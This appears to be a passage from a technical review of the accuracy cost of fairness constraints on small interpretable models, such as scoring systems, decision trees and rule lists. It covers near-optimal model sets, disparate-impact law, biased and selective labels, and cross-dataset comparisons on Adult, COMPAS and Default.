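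SORTD evaluates fairness only after the search, so it avoids the complications that a disparity limit caused for DPF. However, with ten features and four levels of questions, the set can contain more than a trillion trees. SORTD can stop early and still return the best-scoring trees, but it may then miss the fairest tree within the margin.

The alternative is to let a solver minimise the disparity under a limit on error:

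$$\min_f \ \text{disparity}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f^*) + \epsilon, \quad \text{size}(f) \le \alpha.$$

This approach finds the fairest model without listing the others, and if the solver finishes, it also proves that no model in the set is fairer. The approach suits a user with one fairness measure and a firm limit on error. Listing the models is more useful when people want to compare several by criteria that are hard to write as a formula, such as whether the rules make sense to a loan officer.

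### How Langlade and colleagues searched the set

Langlade and colleagues applied the optimisation approach to scoring systems and decision diagrams. Their scoring systems use whole-number points between −50 and 50, and size is the number of nonzero coefficients. Decision diagrams resemble trees, except that branches can merge again. Each question in their diagrams compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, so even a diagram with four questions can be hard to read.

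One method first finds the lowest possible training error, then minimises and maximises the signed parity gap among models with nearly that error. The two results give the full range of gaps in this near-optimal set. Earlier methods of this kind replaced the error rate with a smoother approximation, which tends to make the set look smaller than it is.

Changing the objective from minimising errors to finding an extreme gap required an extra constraint. The solver uses a variable for each person that is 1 if the model is wrong about them, and calculates the prediction from this variable and the true label. Minimising errors keeps the solver from recording correct predictions as mistakes. Under the new objective, a false mistake would change the recorded prediction and could make the gap appear wider than it is. Langlade and colleagues therefore force the variable to 0 for every correct prediction.

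The experiments used five random samples of 500 training examples from each of three datasets, Adult, COMPAS and Default. The error limit was set at 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the way from the best model's error to the majority rule's. The solver proved its answers optimal in every case, after at most five rounds of restarting unfinished runs from earlier solutions. The table gives the average range of parity gaps on Default. A negative gap means that the model predicts default more often for women than for men.

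| Model and maximum size | 1% set | 5% set | 10% set | 20% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring system, 15 coefficients | −0.160 to 0.059 | −0.185 to 0.077 | −0.215 to 0.120 | −0.236 to 0.137 |
| Scoring system, 9 coefficients | no model | −0.098 to −0.017 | −0.124 to −0.009 | −0.176 to 0.053 |
| Decision diagram, 7 questions | −0.279 to 0.193 | −0.280 to 0.200 | −0.310 to 0.229 | −0.330 to 0.244 |
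| Decision diagram, 4 questions | −0.272 to 0.181 | −0.273 to 0.197 | −0.292 to 0.202 | −0.312 to 0.215 |

The margins are smaller than they look. About 22% of the people in Default have a positive label, so the majority rule makes about 110 mistakes on a sample of 500. Langlade and colleagues print one scoring system from the 20% set that makes 79 mistakes, so the best system on that sample makes between 72 and 79. The 1% margin is then less than half a mistake, and the 1% set contains only systems that tie for the best training accuracy. The 5% margin allows one mistake more than the best system makes, and the 20% margin allows six or seven more. Systems with identical training accuracy can therefore have very different parity gaps.

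On COMPAS, scoring systems needed at least 14 coefficients to be in the 1% set and at least five to be in the 20% set. Every five-coefficient system in the 20% set flagged African-American defendants more often than other defendants, by at least 18.7 percentage points on average across the samples. On Adult, every scoring system in the 20% set with fewer than 20 coefficients predicted high incomes more often for men. By the equal opportunity measure, some systems in the same set favoured women.

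The scoring systems could use the sensitive attribute. The one printed for Default gives five points for each of two months with a late payment and two points for each of four other features, one of which is being female. It predicts default above ten points. If a man and a woman both paid late in those two months and have none of the other three features, he scores ten and she scores twelve, so the system predicts default only for her. A lender that needs a group-blind model would have fewer systems to choose from, and the range of gaps could be narrower.

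### What results on 500 training examples can show

The ranges are exact for the 500 people in each sample. If the solver finds no fair system within the error limit, no such system exists for those people. This guarantee does not extend to the population, because the gaps and errors would change in a new sample.

If a sample has 200 men and 300 women, and a model predicts default for 15% of each, the standard error of the parity gap is about 3.3 percentage points. That is about twice the 1.7-point gap at the upper end of the 5% set for nine coefficients. The ends of each range also come from the most extreme systems the search found among many, so those systems' gaps would probably be less extreme on new data.

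The error limit is just as uncertain. If two systems disagree about 25 of 500 people, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1 point, or five people. A limit of one extra mistake therefore excludes many systems that would do equally well, or better, on new applicants. The printed system's accuracy fell from 84.2% on the training data to 80% on the test data, much more than any of the margins.

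Langlade and colleagues conclude that, with at most nine coefficients and a margin of up to 10%, discrimination against women on Default is "certifiably inevitable". Their figures do not support this for every sample. The upper end of the range at a 5% margin averages −0.017 over the samples, with a standard deviation of 0.110. If it had been zero or below in every sample, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 0.04. It must therefore have been positive in at least one sample, which means that some system in the set predicted default more often for men than for women.

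The COMPAS result is stronger. With about 250 people in each group, the standard error of the gap is at most 4.5 points, far below the minimum gap of 18.7 points, and overfitting would make that minimum look too small. But the result applies only to scoring systems with five coefficients. On the same dataset, the range for decision diagrams with four questions went down to −0.10 in the 1% set, so some of them flagged African-American defendants less often than other defendants.

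A range that includes zero also does not guarantee a model with no disparity, because small models change in steps and the solver computed only the two ends of the range. To find the fairest model, an analyst should minimise the absolute disparity and then check the result on unseen data.

### Whether simplicity itself makes models less fair

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that for any simple model of a certain kind, there is a more complex one that is both more accurate and fairer. These simple models put people with different features into the same cell, such as a leaf of a tree, and give everyone in the cell its average score. The decision-maker then fills a fixed number of places from the highest-scoring cells.

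For example, suppose a college has 80 places and 300 applicants, 200 from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged one:

| Test score and essay | Chance of graduating | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, strong | 90% | 60 | 10 |
| High, weak | 60% | 60 | 20 |
| Low, strong | 50% | 40 | 20 |
| Low, weak | 20% | 40 | 50 |

To keep the process simple, the college ignores the essays and fills the places at random from the 150 applicants with high test scores. The next table compares this rule with three others. The college again breaks ties at random.

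| Rule | Expected graduates | Disadvantaged students admitted | Parity disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score only | 59.2 | 16 | 0.16 |
| Disadvantaged applicants with high scores and strong essays first, then test score only | 60 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Test score and group, to maximise graduates | 60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Test score and essay, without the group | 69 | 12.5 | 0.21 |

The second rule is the kind of improvement that the theorem guarantees. It moves up the disadvantaged applicants who are stronger than their cell's average, which raises both the number of graduates and the number of disadvantaged students. The third rule illustrates another result of Kleinberg and Mullainathan. Group membership adds no information if the college reads the essays, but it helps predict essay quality if the college ignores them. Among applicants with high scores, 75% of the advantaged and 70% of the disadvantaged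 would graduate, so a college that ignores essays and cares only about the number of graduates has a reason to prefer the advantaged.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- People with the same features have the same chance of success, whichever group they belong to.
- The better a combination of features, the larger the advantaged group's share of the people who have it.
- Every combination of features occurs in both groups.
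- Different sets of people never have exactly the same average score by coincidence.

In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Agarwal drops the second assumption and changes the measure of fairness. Kleinberg and Mullainathan measure fairness by the disadvantaged group's share of the people admitted, so a perfectly accurate model can score badly. Agarwal instead adds up the model's mistakes, giving more weight to those that hurt the disadvantaged group, so a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly fair. In the proof, Agarwal moves a small part of the best disadvantaged applicants in a mixed cell into a cell of their own, much as the college's second rule does. Agarwal points out that the framework does not cover linear classifiers, which would leave out most scoring systems.

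These theorems matter less for a lender that must be group-blind. The improved rule in the example gives priority to disadvantaged applicants, which requires knowing who they are. Without that information, reading the essays raises the expected number of graduates from 59.2 to 69 but lowers the number of disadvantaged students from 16 to 12.5. The theorems also assume that the decision-maker knows the true averages, but an analyst with limited data may overfit by adding cells. Nor do they guarantee a large improvement, and the second rule in the example gains less than one graduate.

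The theorems compare a simple model with a complex one, whereas the accuracy cost of fairness compares two models of the same class, so the theorems also do not show that a simple model has a higher cost. If the college has to be group-blind and keep the disparity within 0.16, ranking by test score alone already complies and loses no accuracy. Ranking by both features does not comply, so the college would have to give up some of the 69 graduates. The more complex ranking can have a higher cost and still be more accurate.

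### How much simple models lose in practice

Experiments suggest a smaller loss in accuracy. On Default, reducing scoring systems from 15 coefficients to nine added only one or two mistakes per 500 training examples. Arslan and colleagues cite findings that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may be negligible in some applications. The average gap in the FairOCT experiments was larger, at 4.2 points, but this is probably an overestimate.

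The effect on the choice of models was much greater. In the 5% set on Default, parity gaps spanned a range of 0.262 with 15 coefficients but only 0.081 with nine. A lender could therefore simplify its scoring system with almost no loss of accuracy but lose most of its freedom to pick a fairer one. It would not notice this by comparing accuracy alone, so it should search for fair models at several sizes before fixing the limit on coefficients.

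Hybrid interpretable models use readable rules for some people and a complex model for the rest, to try to keep the complex model's accuracy. One such model for COMPAS predicts that a defendant aged 30 or over with no prior crimes will not reoffend, applies two more rules, and sends everyone else to a random forest. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) measured whether groups defined by age, sex or race were equally likely to get a decision from the readable rules. It tested four training methods on COMPAS, Adult and a census dataset on employment.

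The complete near-optimal set was too large to compute, so the researchers approximated it. For each method, they chose ten settings, trained one model per setting on the original data and 1,000 more on resampled data, and kept the distinct models with nearly the best accuracy. In some of these models, the gap between groups in access to readable decisions was close to 100 percentage points. The gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of people. With one method on COMPAS, African-American defendants generally got readable decisions less often than other groups.

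Jabbar Zare and colleagues then limited this gap to 5 points during training. On test data the gap fell sharply, while accuracy hardly changed and the rule lists became only slightly longer. On COMPAS, even limiting the gap between men and women to 1 point did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The limit applies to who gets a readable decision and does not constrain the predictions, so these results don't measure how much demographic parity or equal opportunity would reduce accuracy.

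Disparities in the predictions often fell too, though. For one method on COMPAS, among the models whose rules covered the most people, tightening the limit on the gap between men and women from 25 points to 5 lowered the average equal opportunity disparity from about 0.25 to 0.18 and the parity disparity from about 0.22 to 0.16. Both lower figures are still far above a tolerance such as 0.05, so a lender that wants fair predictions from a hybrid model would have to constrain the predictions directly.

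### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

US discrimination law has its own version of the search for a fairer model of equal accuracy. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) sets out the three steps that courts generally follow in employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act:

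1. The plaintiff shows that a neutral-looking practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group.
2. The employer can reply that the practice is a "business necessity", meaning that it demonstrably serves an important and legitimate goal.
3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists, which serves the same goal with less disparate impact and which the employer could have found without undue hardship.

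If a near-optimal set contains a fairer model, the plaintiff can propose that model at the third step. Langlade and colleagues suggest that if every model in the set disadvantages the same group, the employer or lender can use this to argue business necessity. Their results show how much that argument depends on the chosen limits. On Default, the 5% range excludes zero with nine coefficients but includes it with 15. A lender relying on the nine-coefficient result would have to justify that limit and explain why it could not use a decision diagram.

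A model that looks better on existing data is not enough either. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives an extreme example, in which a plaintiff could propose a rule that approves only the people with positive labels in the lender's development data and everyone who applied after the lender's model went into use. If no two applicants are identical, this rule has perfect accuracy on the development data and no disparity among the later applicants, but it is useless for new ones.

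Courts usually have no fresh data for testing a proposed model, because both sides have already seen the existing data. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court has to judge whether the model can reasonably be expected to work on new people, partly by comparing its complexity with that of the original. This favours small trees and rule lists, which cannot single out individual applicants. They also prove that finding a fairer model of equal usefulness is computationally hard in general, but argue that this is unlikely to prevent a search in practice. In some of their tests, randomly generating alternative models reduced disparity on unseen data without any loss of usefulness.

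The alternative does not have to be free. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), courts have accepted that a less discriminatory practice may bring some administrative costs. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Consider the Alternatives*, propose a way to decide how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. They rule out a model if another one reduces its disparity by enough to justify the lost accuracy, at an exchange rate γ set in advance. Among the five rule lists, moving from the most accurate to the fairest lowers the disparity by 0.18 and accuracy by 0.03. If one unit of accuracy is worth five units of fairness, the gain of 0.18 exceeds the price of 0.15, so the lender may not use the most accurate list. If it is worth seven, the price is 0.21 and the list is acceptable. (Rothblum and Yona also rescale the two quantities, which this example leaves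 out.)

A fixed error margin always leads to a model with close to the best accuracy, but this exchange rate may lead to a much less accurate one. Rothblum and Yona see this as an advantage when all the accurate models are very unfair. They also account for the direction of the disparity. If a model favours men, only a model that reduces that advantage can rule it out.

The law also limits the search by forbidding disparate treatment. Laufer and colleagues explain that this covers decisions that explicitly take a protected characteristic into account. A scoring system that adds points for being female is therefore a risky alternative even if its overall approval rates are equal, and so is a rule that moves members of one group ahead.

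The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change took effect on July 21, 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

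It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the bureau over the change, as their lawyers announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

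The CFPB's rule covers only credit. In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so a regulator cannot remove it by changing a regulation. An employer that screens applicants with a simple model may still have to defend it against a plaintiff who finds a fairer model.

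## Accuracy measured against biased or incomplete labels

An employer that compares its screening model with a fairer one usually scores both against the labels in its own records. Every accuracy loss in the earlier sections depends on such labels, and so do the lower bounds derived from base rates. If the labels are wrong, the fairer model may be more accurate even though it scores lower.

Label bias means that the recorded label depends on a person's group as well as on the truth, for example because managers rate women lower than equally good men. A proxy label records something other than what the user wants to predict. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of semester grades standing in for a student's potential. With selective labels, the outcome is visible only for people whom someone approved or released, so a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have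 repaid.

A proxy can also be biased. COMPAS uses rearrest to stand in for reoffending. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs. Police nevertheless arrest Black people for drug offences at more than twice the rate of white people. The limited evidence at the time suggested that unequal enforcement mattered little for violent crime, but *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest for violent crime also varies with the offender's race.

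### How a constraint can raise true accuracy

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, and half of each group is qualified. The employer trains a model on ratings by managers, who rate group A correctly but rate 30 of the 50 qualified people in group B as unqualified. The table compares the case where the managers miss the same share of qualified people in every category with the case where they miss only people who learned the job through experience.

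| Background | People in each group | Qualified | Rated qualified in B, scattered mistakes | Rated qualified in B, concentrated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Experience | 30 | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| Short course | 30 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| None of these | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is allowed to use group membership, and without a constraint it approves a category if managers rated more than half of its members as qualified. In group A, it approves the 40 people with a degree or experience. When the rating mistakes are scattered, it refuses everyone in group B, because managers rated no more than 40% of any category there as qualified. Demographic parity then requires the model to approve 40 people in group B, and approving the 40 with a degree or experience adds the fewest recorded errors.

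When the mistakes are concentrated, the unconstrained model approves only ten people in group B, those with degrees. Parity requires 30 more approvals. The 30 people with a short course have the best remaining ratings, so the constrained model approves them, although only ten are qualified. It still refuses the 30 people with experience, all of whom are qualified.

| Managers' mistakes | Model | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
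|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | No constraint | 85% | 70% |
| Scattered | Exact parity | 81% | 90% |
| Concentrated | No constraint | 90% | 75% |
| Concentrated | Exact parity | 85% | 70% |

When mistakes in the labels are scattered, parity lowers measured accuracy by 4 percentage points but raises true accuracy by 20. When the mistakes are concentrated, parity lowers both measured and true accuracy by 5 points.

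A constraint still cannot make the best possible model more accurate. An employer with the true labels would approve the same 40 people in each group without a constraint, and would get both 90% accuracy and parity. The constraint helps in the first case only because the model was trained on labels that contained the managers' mistakes.

Label errors affect some fairness measures more than others. Demographic parity doesn't use labels, so label errors cannot distort its disparity. Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, which are still measured correctly when the mistakes are scattered, because the managers miss the same share of qualified people in each category. Equalized odds also compares false positive rates, which these mistakes do distort. The 90% model approves 24 of the 80 people in group B whom managers rated unqualified, so its recorded false positive rate is 30% in group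 B and zero in group A, although the true rate is zero in both.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated lending with a different form of label bias and found that enforcing any fairness measure except demographic parity failed, because the others all depended on the biased label. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), more label corruption in face photographs lowered the measured gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

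### The experiments of Wick, Panda and Tristan

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) used data with both true and biased labels. They generated some datasets from scratch, with true labels that did not depend on the group. They also took COMPAS, treated its recidivism labels as true, and generated biased labels from them at varying rates. For one set of COMPAS tests, they sampled the data so that both groups had the same base rate.

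They compared an ordinary classifier with three fairness methods, all trained on biased labels. One method penalised disparity on the training data, another reweighted the training records, and the third, their own, penalised disparity on extra unlabelled data. They scored each by F1, which combines precision with the true positive rate, and averaged the results over ten runs.

The fairer classifiers sometimes scored worse than the ordinary one on biased test labels, but they scored better on unbiased labels, and their lead grew as the researchers added label bias. When the COMPAS groups kept their original base rates, fairness lowered the score on the true labels when label bias was small and raised it only when the bias was large enough.

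In a second experiment, Wick and colleagues held label bias at 20% and introduced selection bias by making positive examples from the protected group rarer in the training data. The ordinary classifier became unfair to the protected group, while the two methods that relied on training data overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. All three lost accuracy. The method that used unlabelled data stayed close to parity because those data had no selection bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines these results and disagrees about reweighting, which it says corrects selection bias but not label bias.

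The main finding follows partly from the set-up, because Wick and colleagues made the true labels independent of the group. They point out that the improvement was still not guaranteed, since a classifier that guesses at random is also fair. They also say their conclusions do not apply where the groups really differ. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019 for its ideas, according to the published meta-review, although the reviewers remained dissatisfied with the execution. None of the classifiers was a tree or a rule list.

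*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives a theoretical result for training data that underrepresent one group or mislabel its members. For a simple kind of data, an equal opportunity constraint can recover the most accurate classifier for the true population. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends this to any model class, which would include small trees, provided that the best classifier in the class is itself fair and robust and the amount of bias meets certain conditions. If the groups' base rates still differ once the labels are corrected, the best tree may well violate demographic parity, and a parity constraint then reduces true accuracy.

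*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some positive training labels in the disadvantaged group to negative. This harmed fairness considerably more than having few people from that group in the data. Even when the label bias was weak, leaving the group out of the training data altogether gave fairer results than including it.

### An ideal distribution with no trade-off

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume that the labels are correct but the features are biased, separating qualified from unqualified people less well in the disadvantaged group. In their example, exam scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is qualified. Qualified people average 4 in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group.

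The most accurate cut-off is halfway between the two averages, which is 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. (The paper prints 1.5 for the second, but its own formula gives 2.5.) With these cut-offs, 2.3% of qualified people fail in the advantaged group and 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. A cut-off of 2 for everyone gives equal opportunity but lowers accuracy in the disadvantaged group from 93.3% to 90.9%, because more unqualified people pass. If unqualified people averaged 0 in both groups, 2 would be the most accurate cut-off for everyone, with 97.7% accuracy, so equal opportunity would not lower accuracy.

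Dutta and colleagues prove that whenever one group is harder to predict, there is an ideal distribution on which a classifier that is fair on the observed data is also the most accurate. They measure accuracy with an approximation of the error rate, and their main proof assumes that qualified and unqualified people are equally common in each group. The ideal distribution is not unique, and treating it as ideal also requires assuming that both groups would be equally predictable if the data were unbiased.

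Because the proof applies to any such dataset, an ideal distribution exists even when the groups really do differ in how predictable they are, so its existence is not evidence that a particular dataset is biased. An employer whose next applicants have the same noisy exam scores will also still make the extra mistakes, even if an ideal distribution exists.

Better features can reduce those mistakes. Dutta and colleagues add a second test to their example. Unqualified people in the disadvantaged group average 1 on this test, and qualified people average 2. With both tests, the group's accuracy under the same fairness requirement rises from 90.9% to 92.7%, and the accuracy cost falls from 2.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

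### The disputed labels in COMPAS

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) apply the argument about labels to the COMPAS risk tool. They trained models to predict whether COMPAS had given a defendant a high risk score (6 or more out of 10). Imposing demographic parity lowered accuracy by 30.93% for Black defendants and 4.51% for others.

That accuracy measures agreement with the tool's rating, so the large loss for Black defendants does not show that the fair model was worse at predicting crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then used follow-up data on who reoffended within two years. The number of reoffenders the model missed fell from 63 to 2 among Black defendants and from 27 to 1 among others. They conclude that fairness does not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. The drop in missed reoffenders is not enough to show this, because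 a model that flagged everyone would miss nobody. The accuracy cost also depends on how many people the fair model wrongly flagged. The follow-up data are also limited because, as they acknowledge, reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes.

Fogliato and colleagues ask how much hidden reoffending would change the conclusions. They assume for simplicity that there are no false arrests and that the hidden reoffenders are all white. If $\alpha_1$ is the share of white defendants who reoffended undetected and whom the tool flagged, and $\alpha_0$ the share who reoffended undetected and whom it did not flag, then

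$$\text{true accuracy} = \text{recorded accuracy} + \alpha_1 - \alpha_0.$$

The tool's recorded AUC for white defendants is about 0.69. If 5% of them reoffended without being recorded, the true AUC could be from 0.63 to 0.76. At 12%, which would make the reoffending rates of Black and white defendants equal, it could be from 0.51 to 0.84. In most of the 12% scenarios, the gaps in error rates between the groups were larger than the recorded ones, so equal reoffending rates would not necessarily make the tool fair.

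### Reporting the cost under several error rates

To estimate how label errors affect the accuracy cost, an analyst needs to consider only the people about whom the two models disagree. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants, and the only difference between the models is that the constrained one approves 60 more people from group B. Managers rated 20 of them qualified and 40 unqualified, so the constrained model makes 20 more recorded errors overall, a cost of 2 percentage points. If one of the 40 was in fact qualified, the cost falls by 0.2 points, because the constrained model has one more correct decision and the unconstrained model has one fewer.

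| Share of the 40 who were in fact qualified | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 points |
| 10% | 1.2 points |
| 25% | 0 |
| 40% | −1.2 points |

The break-even share of 25% is worth reporting next to the 2 points so that readers can judge whether managers are likely to be wrong that often. The table holds the two models fixed, but retraining them on corrected labels could change both.

The employer can also check the ratings, for instance by having new assessors review work samples without seeing the applicants' group or the models' predictions. In a dataset 100 times as large, 4,000 people would be in the same position as these 40. If the assessors reviewed a random 100 of them and found 25 qualified, the 95% interval for the qualified share would be about 16% to 34%, and the accuracy cost would be between about −0.7 and 0.7 percentage points. The assessors should also check some of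 the positive ratings, since those can be wrong too.

No one can audit undetected crimes this way. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) estimates offending from surveys of crime victims and drug users, and divides arrests by the estimated chance that an offence leads to arrest. If two groups have 100 arrests each, but police make an arrest for half of the first group's offences and a quarter of the second's, the first group committed 200 offences and the second committed 400.

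*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) lets users describe how they think the bias arose, then trains a model to predict the unbiased labels. This can handle concentrated mistakes that a parity constraint would miss, but only if the user describes them correctly. Training under several plausible descriptions would show how much the result depends on the description.

### Outcomes seen only for approved applicants

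*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that demographic parity can still be estimated directly when labels are selective, because it depends only on decisions. Accuracy and equal opportunity require outcomes, some of which are missing. COMPAS has the same gap because it leaves out defendants who stayed in jail.

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, fill the gap by extrapolation while searching a near-optimal set for fairer models:

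1. Train a model of the outcome on the approved applicants.
2. Use it to estimate the probability of default for the refused applicants, or for everyone.
3. Train and score the candidate models on all applicants, with these estimates in place of the missing labels.

The method assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded features have the same risk, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. The first assumption fails if loan officers acted on something they did not record, such as an impression from an interview.

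Coston and colleagues tested it on 7,414 loan applications to an Australian bank, which had funded 44.9% of them. They compared applicants from disadvantaged regions with the rest. Because the outcomes of unfunded loans were unknown, they simulated funding decisions and defaults from models fitted to the real data. Evaluating the models on only the funded applicants understated disparities for every method and overstated the AUC of the models that had not used extrapolation. The simulated funding decisions depended only on recorded features, so the test could not show what happens when the first assumption fails.

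An alternative is to weight each approved applicant by one over their probability of approval, so that those who resemble refused applicants count more. *Don't Throw it Away!* warns that the results become unstable when some of these probabilities are small.

An analyst can set limits on a model's accuracy without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. If a lender has outcomes for 600 of 1,000 applicants and a model correctly predicts 480 of them, its accuracy on all 1,000 is between 48% and 88%. The limits on the accuracy cost are narrower if the models with and without the fairness constraint disagree on only 50 of the applicants without outcomes, because those 50 can change the cost by at most 5 points in either direction.

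Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use a stricter version of this idea to test whether a lender could replace its current model. They fill in every missing outcome with the current model's own prediction, the assumption most favourable to that model. If another model is still more accurate for both groups and has no greater demographic parity disparity, it is better whatever the missing outcomes were. Their theory covers all possible models, so the better model may be too complex to read, but an analyst can apply the same check to any two small trees.

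## Comparing the cost across datasets

Under a parity limit of 0.05, small decision trees lost about 3 percentage points of accuracy on Adult, 4 on a Dutch census dataset and 7 to 8 on COMPAS. These losses are calculated from accuracies in *Supplementary Material for Fair and Optimal Decision Trees* (van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, 2022). The ranking of the three datasets depends partly on how the loss is measured.

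### Choices that can reverse a ranking

| | Adult | Dutch census | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost by exact trees | 3.0 points | 4.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Share of the gain over the majority rule lost | 37% | 14% | 62% |
| Accuracy lost by greedy trees | 5.4 points | 13.2 points | 11.1 points |
| Disparity without a limit | 0.178 | 0.141 | 0.164 |

All the losses are relative to the same unconstrained exact tree, which has up to three levels of questions. Parity lowers accuracy by more percentage points on the Dutch census than on Adult. But the loss on the Dutch census is a smaller share of the tree's improvement over the majority rule, because the unconstrained tree is 29.0 points more accurate than that rule on the Dutch census and only 8.2 points more accurate on Adult.

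The order changes again when the trees are trained with greedy splits and relabelled leaves, and the Dutch census then has the largest accuracy loss of the three datasets. The greedy trees had average disparities of 0.02 or less, so they lost accuracy by being fairer than the limit required.

The tolerance also affects how much accuracy is lost. At 0.15, the unconstrained Dutch tree already complies and loses no accuracy, while the trees for Adult and COMPAS still have to change. Even slightly exceeding a disparity limit can change which method ranks first. Van der Linden and colleagues compared only methods whose average test disparity was below 5%. Their exact trees for Adult had 80.4% accuracy but did not qualify because their disparity averaged 5.1%, so the greedy method ranked first with 78.0%.

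The choice of fairness measure affects accuracy more on some datasets than on others. In the 2019 rule lists, an equal opportunity limit changed no predictions on Adult, while a parity limit lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. On COMPAS, the two limits lowered accuracy by about the same amount. The effect of model size also varies by dataset. Trees with two levels of questions reach nearly the highest accuracy on COMPAS and German Credit, but deeper trees do better on Adult. Limiting every tree to two levels would therefore lower accuracy on Adult before any fairness limit is applied, but hardly change it on COMPAS.

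The definition of the groups can determine whether a correction seems to work. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* compared six racial groups on COMPAS, using a test set with seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. For logistic regression, the parity correction appeared to raise the largest gap between groups from 0.545 to 0.714. When the comparison included only groups with at least 30 people in the test set, the correction lowered the gap from 0.385 to 0.187. Excluding eight of the 1,235 people tested therefore reversed the result.

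Other choices matter less, such as whether to include race among the model's inputs. The same study analysed one law school dataset both ways. For gradient boosting, the disparity before correction was 0.351 with race included and 0.342 without it.

### Twelve datasets and one kind of tree

Van der Linden and colleagues held most of these choices fixed in their 2022 experiments with DPF, the exact tree search. They used demographic parity, trees with at most three levels, and 12 public datasets with two groups each. All figures in the next table are in percentage points, with a tolerance of 5 points. The base-rate gaps are calculated from the published counts of people by group and label.

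| Dataset | Base-rate gap | Disparity without a limit | Gain over the majority rule | Apparent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci (firefighters' exam) | 30.3 | 30.3 | 47.5 | 34.0 |
| Adult | 19.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS | 9.7 | 16.4 | 12.2 | 7.6 |
| Dutch census | 29.8 | 14.1 | 29.0 | 4.0 |
| Student grades, mathematics | 6.6 | 6.3 | 26.3 | 7.9 |
| German Credit | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Communities and Crime | 11.2 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
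| Student grades, Portuguese | 5.7 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Open University students | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| COMPAS, violent crime only | 6.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Bank | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| KDD census income | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The apparent cost is only an approximation, because it is the unconstrained tree's accuracy on the full dataset it was trained on minus the constrained tree's average accuracy on unseen data. Part of the difference therefore comes from overfitting, which would lower test accuracy even without a fairness constraint.

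The bottom six rows show how large this part can be. In these rows, the unconstrained tree already has a disparity below 5 points, so the limit does not reduce accuracy on the training data. The apparent accuracy loss is still 3.2 points for the Portuguese grades, a dataset of 649 students, and 0.8 points or less on the five larger datasets.

By that standard, most of the loss on Adult and the Dutch census is probably real, since both have more than 45,000 records. Much of the loss on COMPAS is probably real too, although the constrained trees' accuracy there had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. For German Credit and the mathematics grades, the unconstrained disparity is barely above the limit and the datasets are small, so overfitting may explain most of the loss. Ricci has only 118 people, with about 30 in each test set. The constrained trees still had an average test disparity of 13.4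 points there, so the 34-point loss does not measure how much accuracy trees lose by keeping disparity within 5 points.

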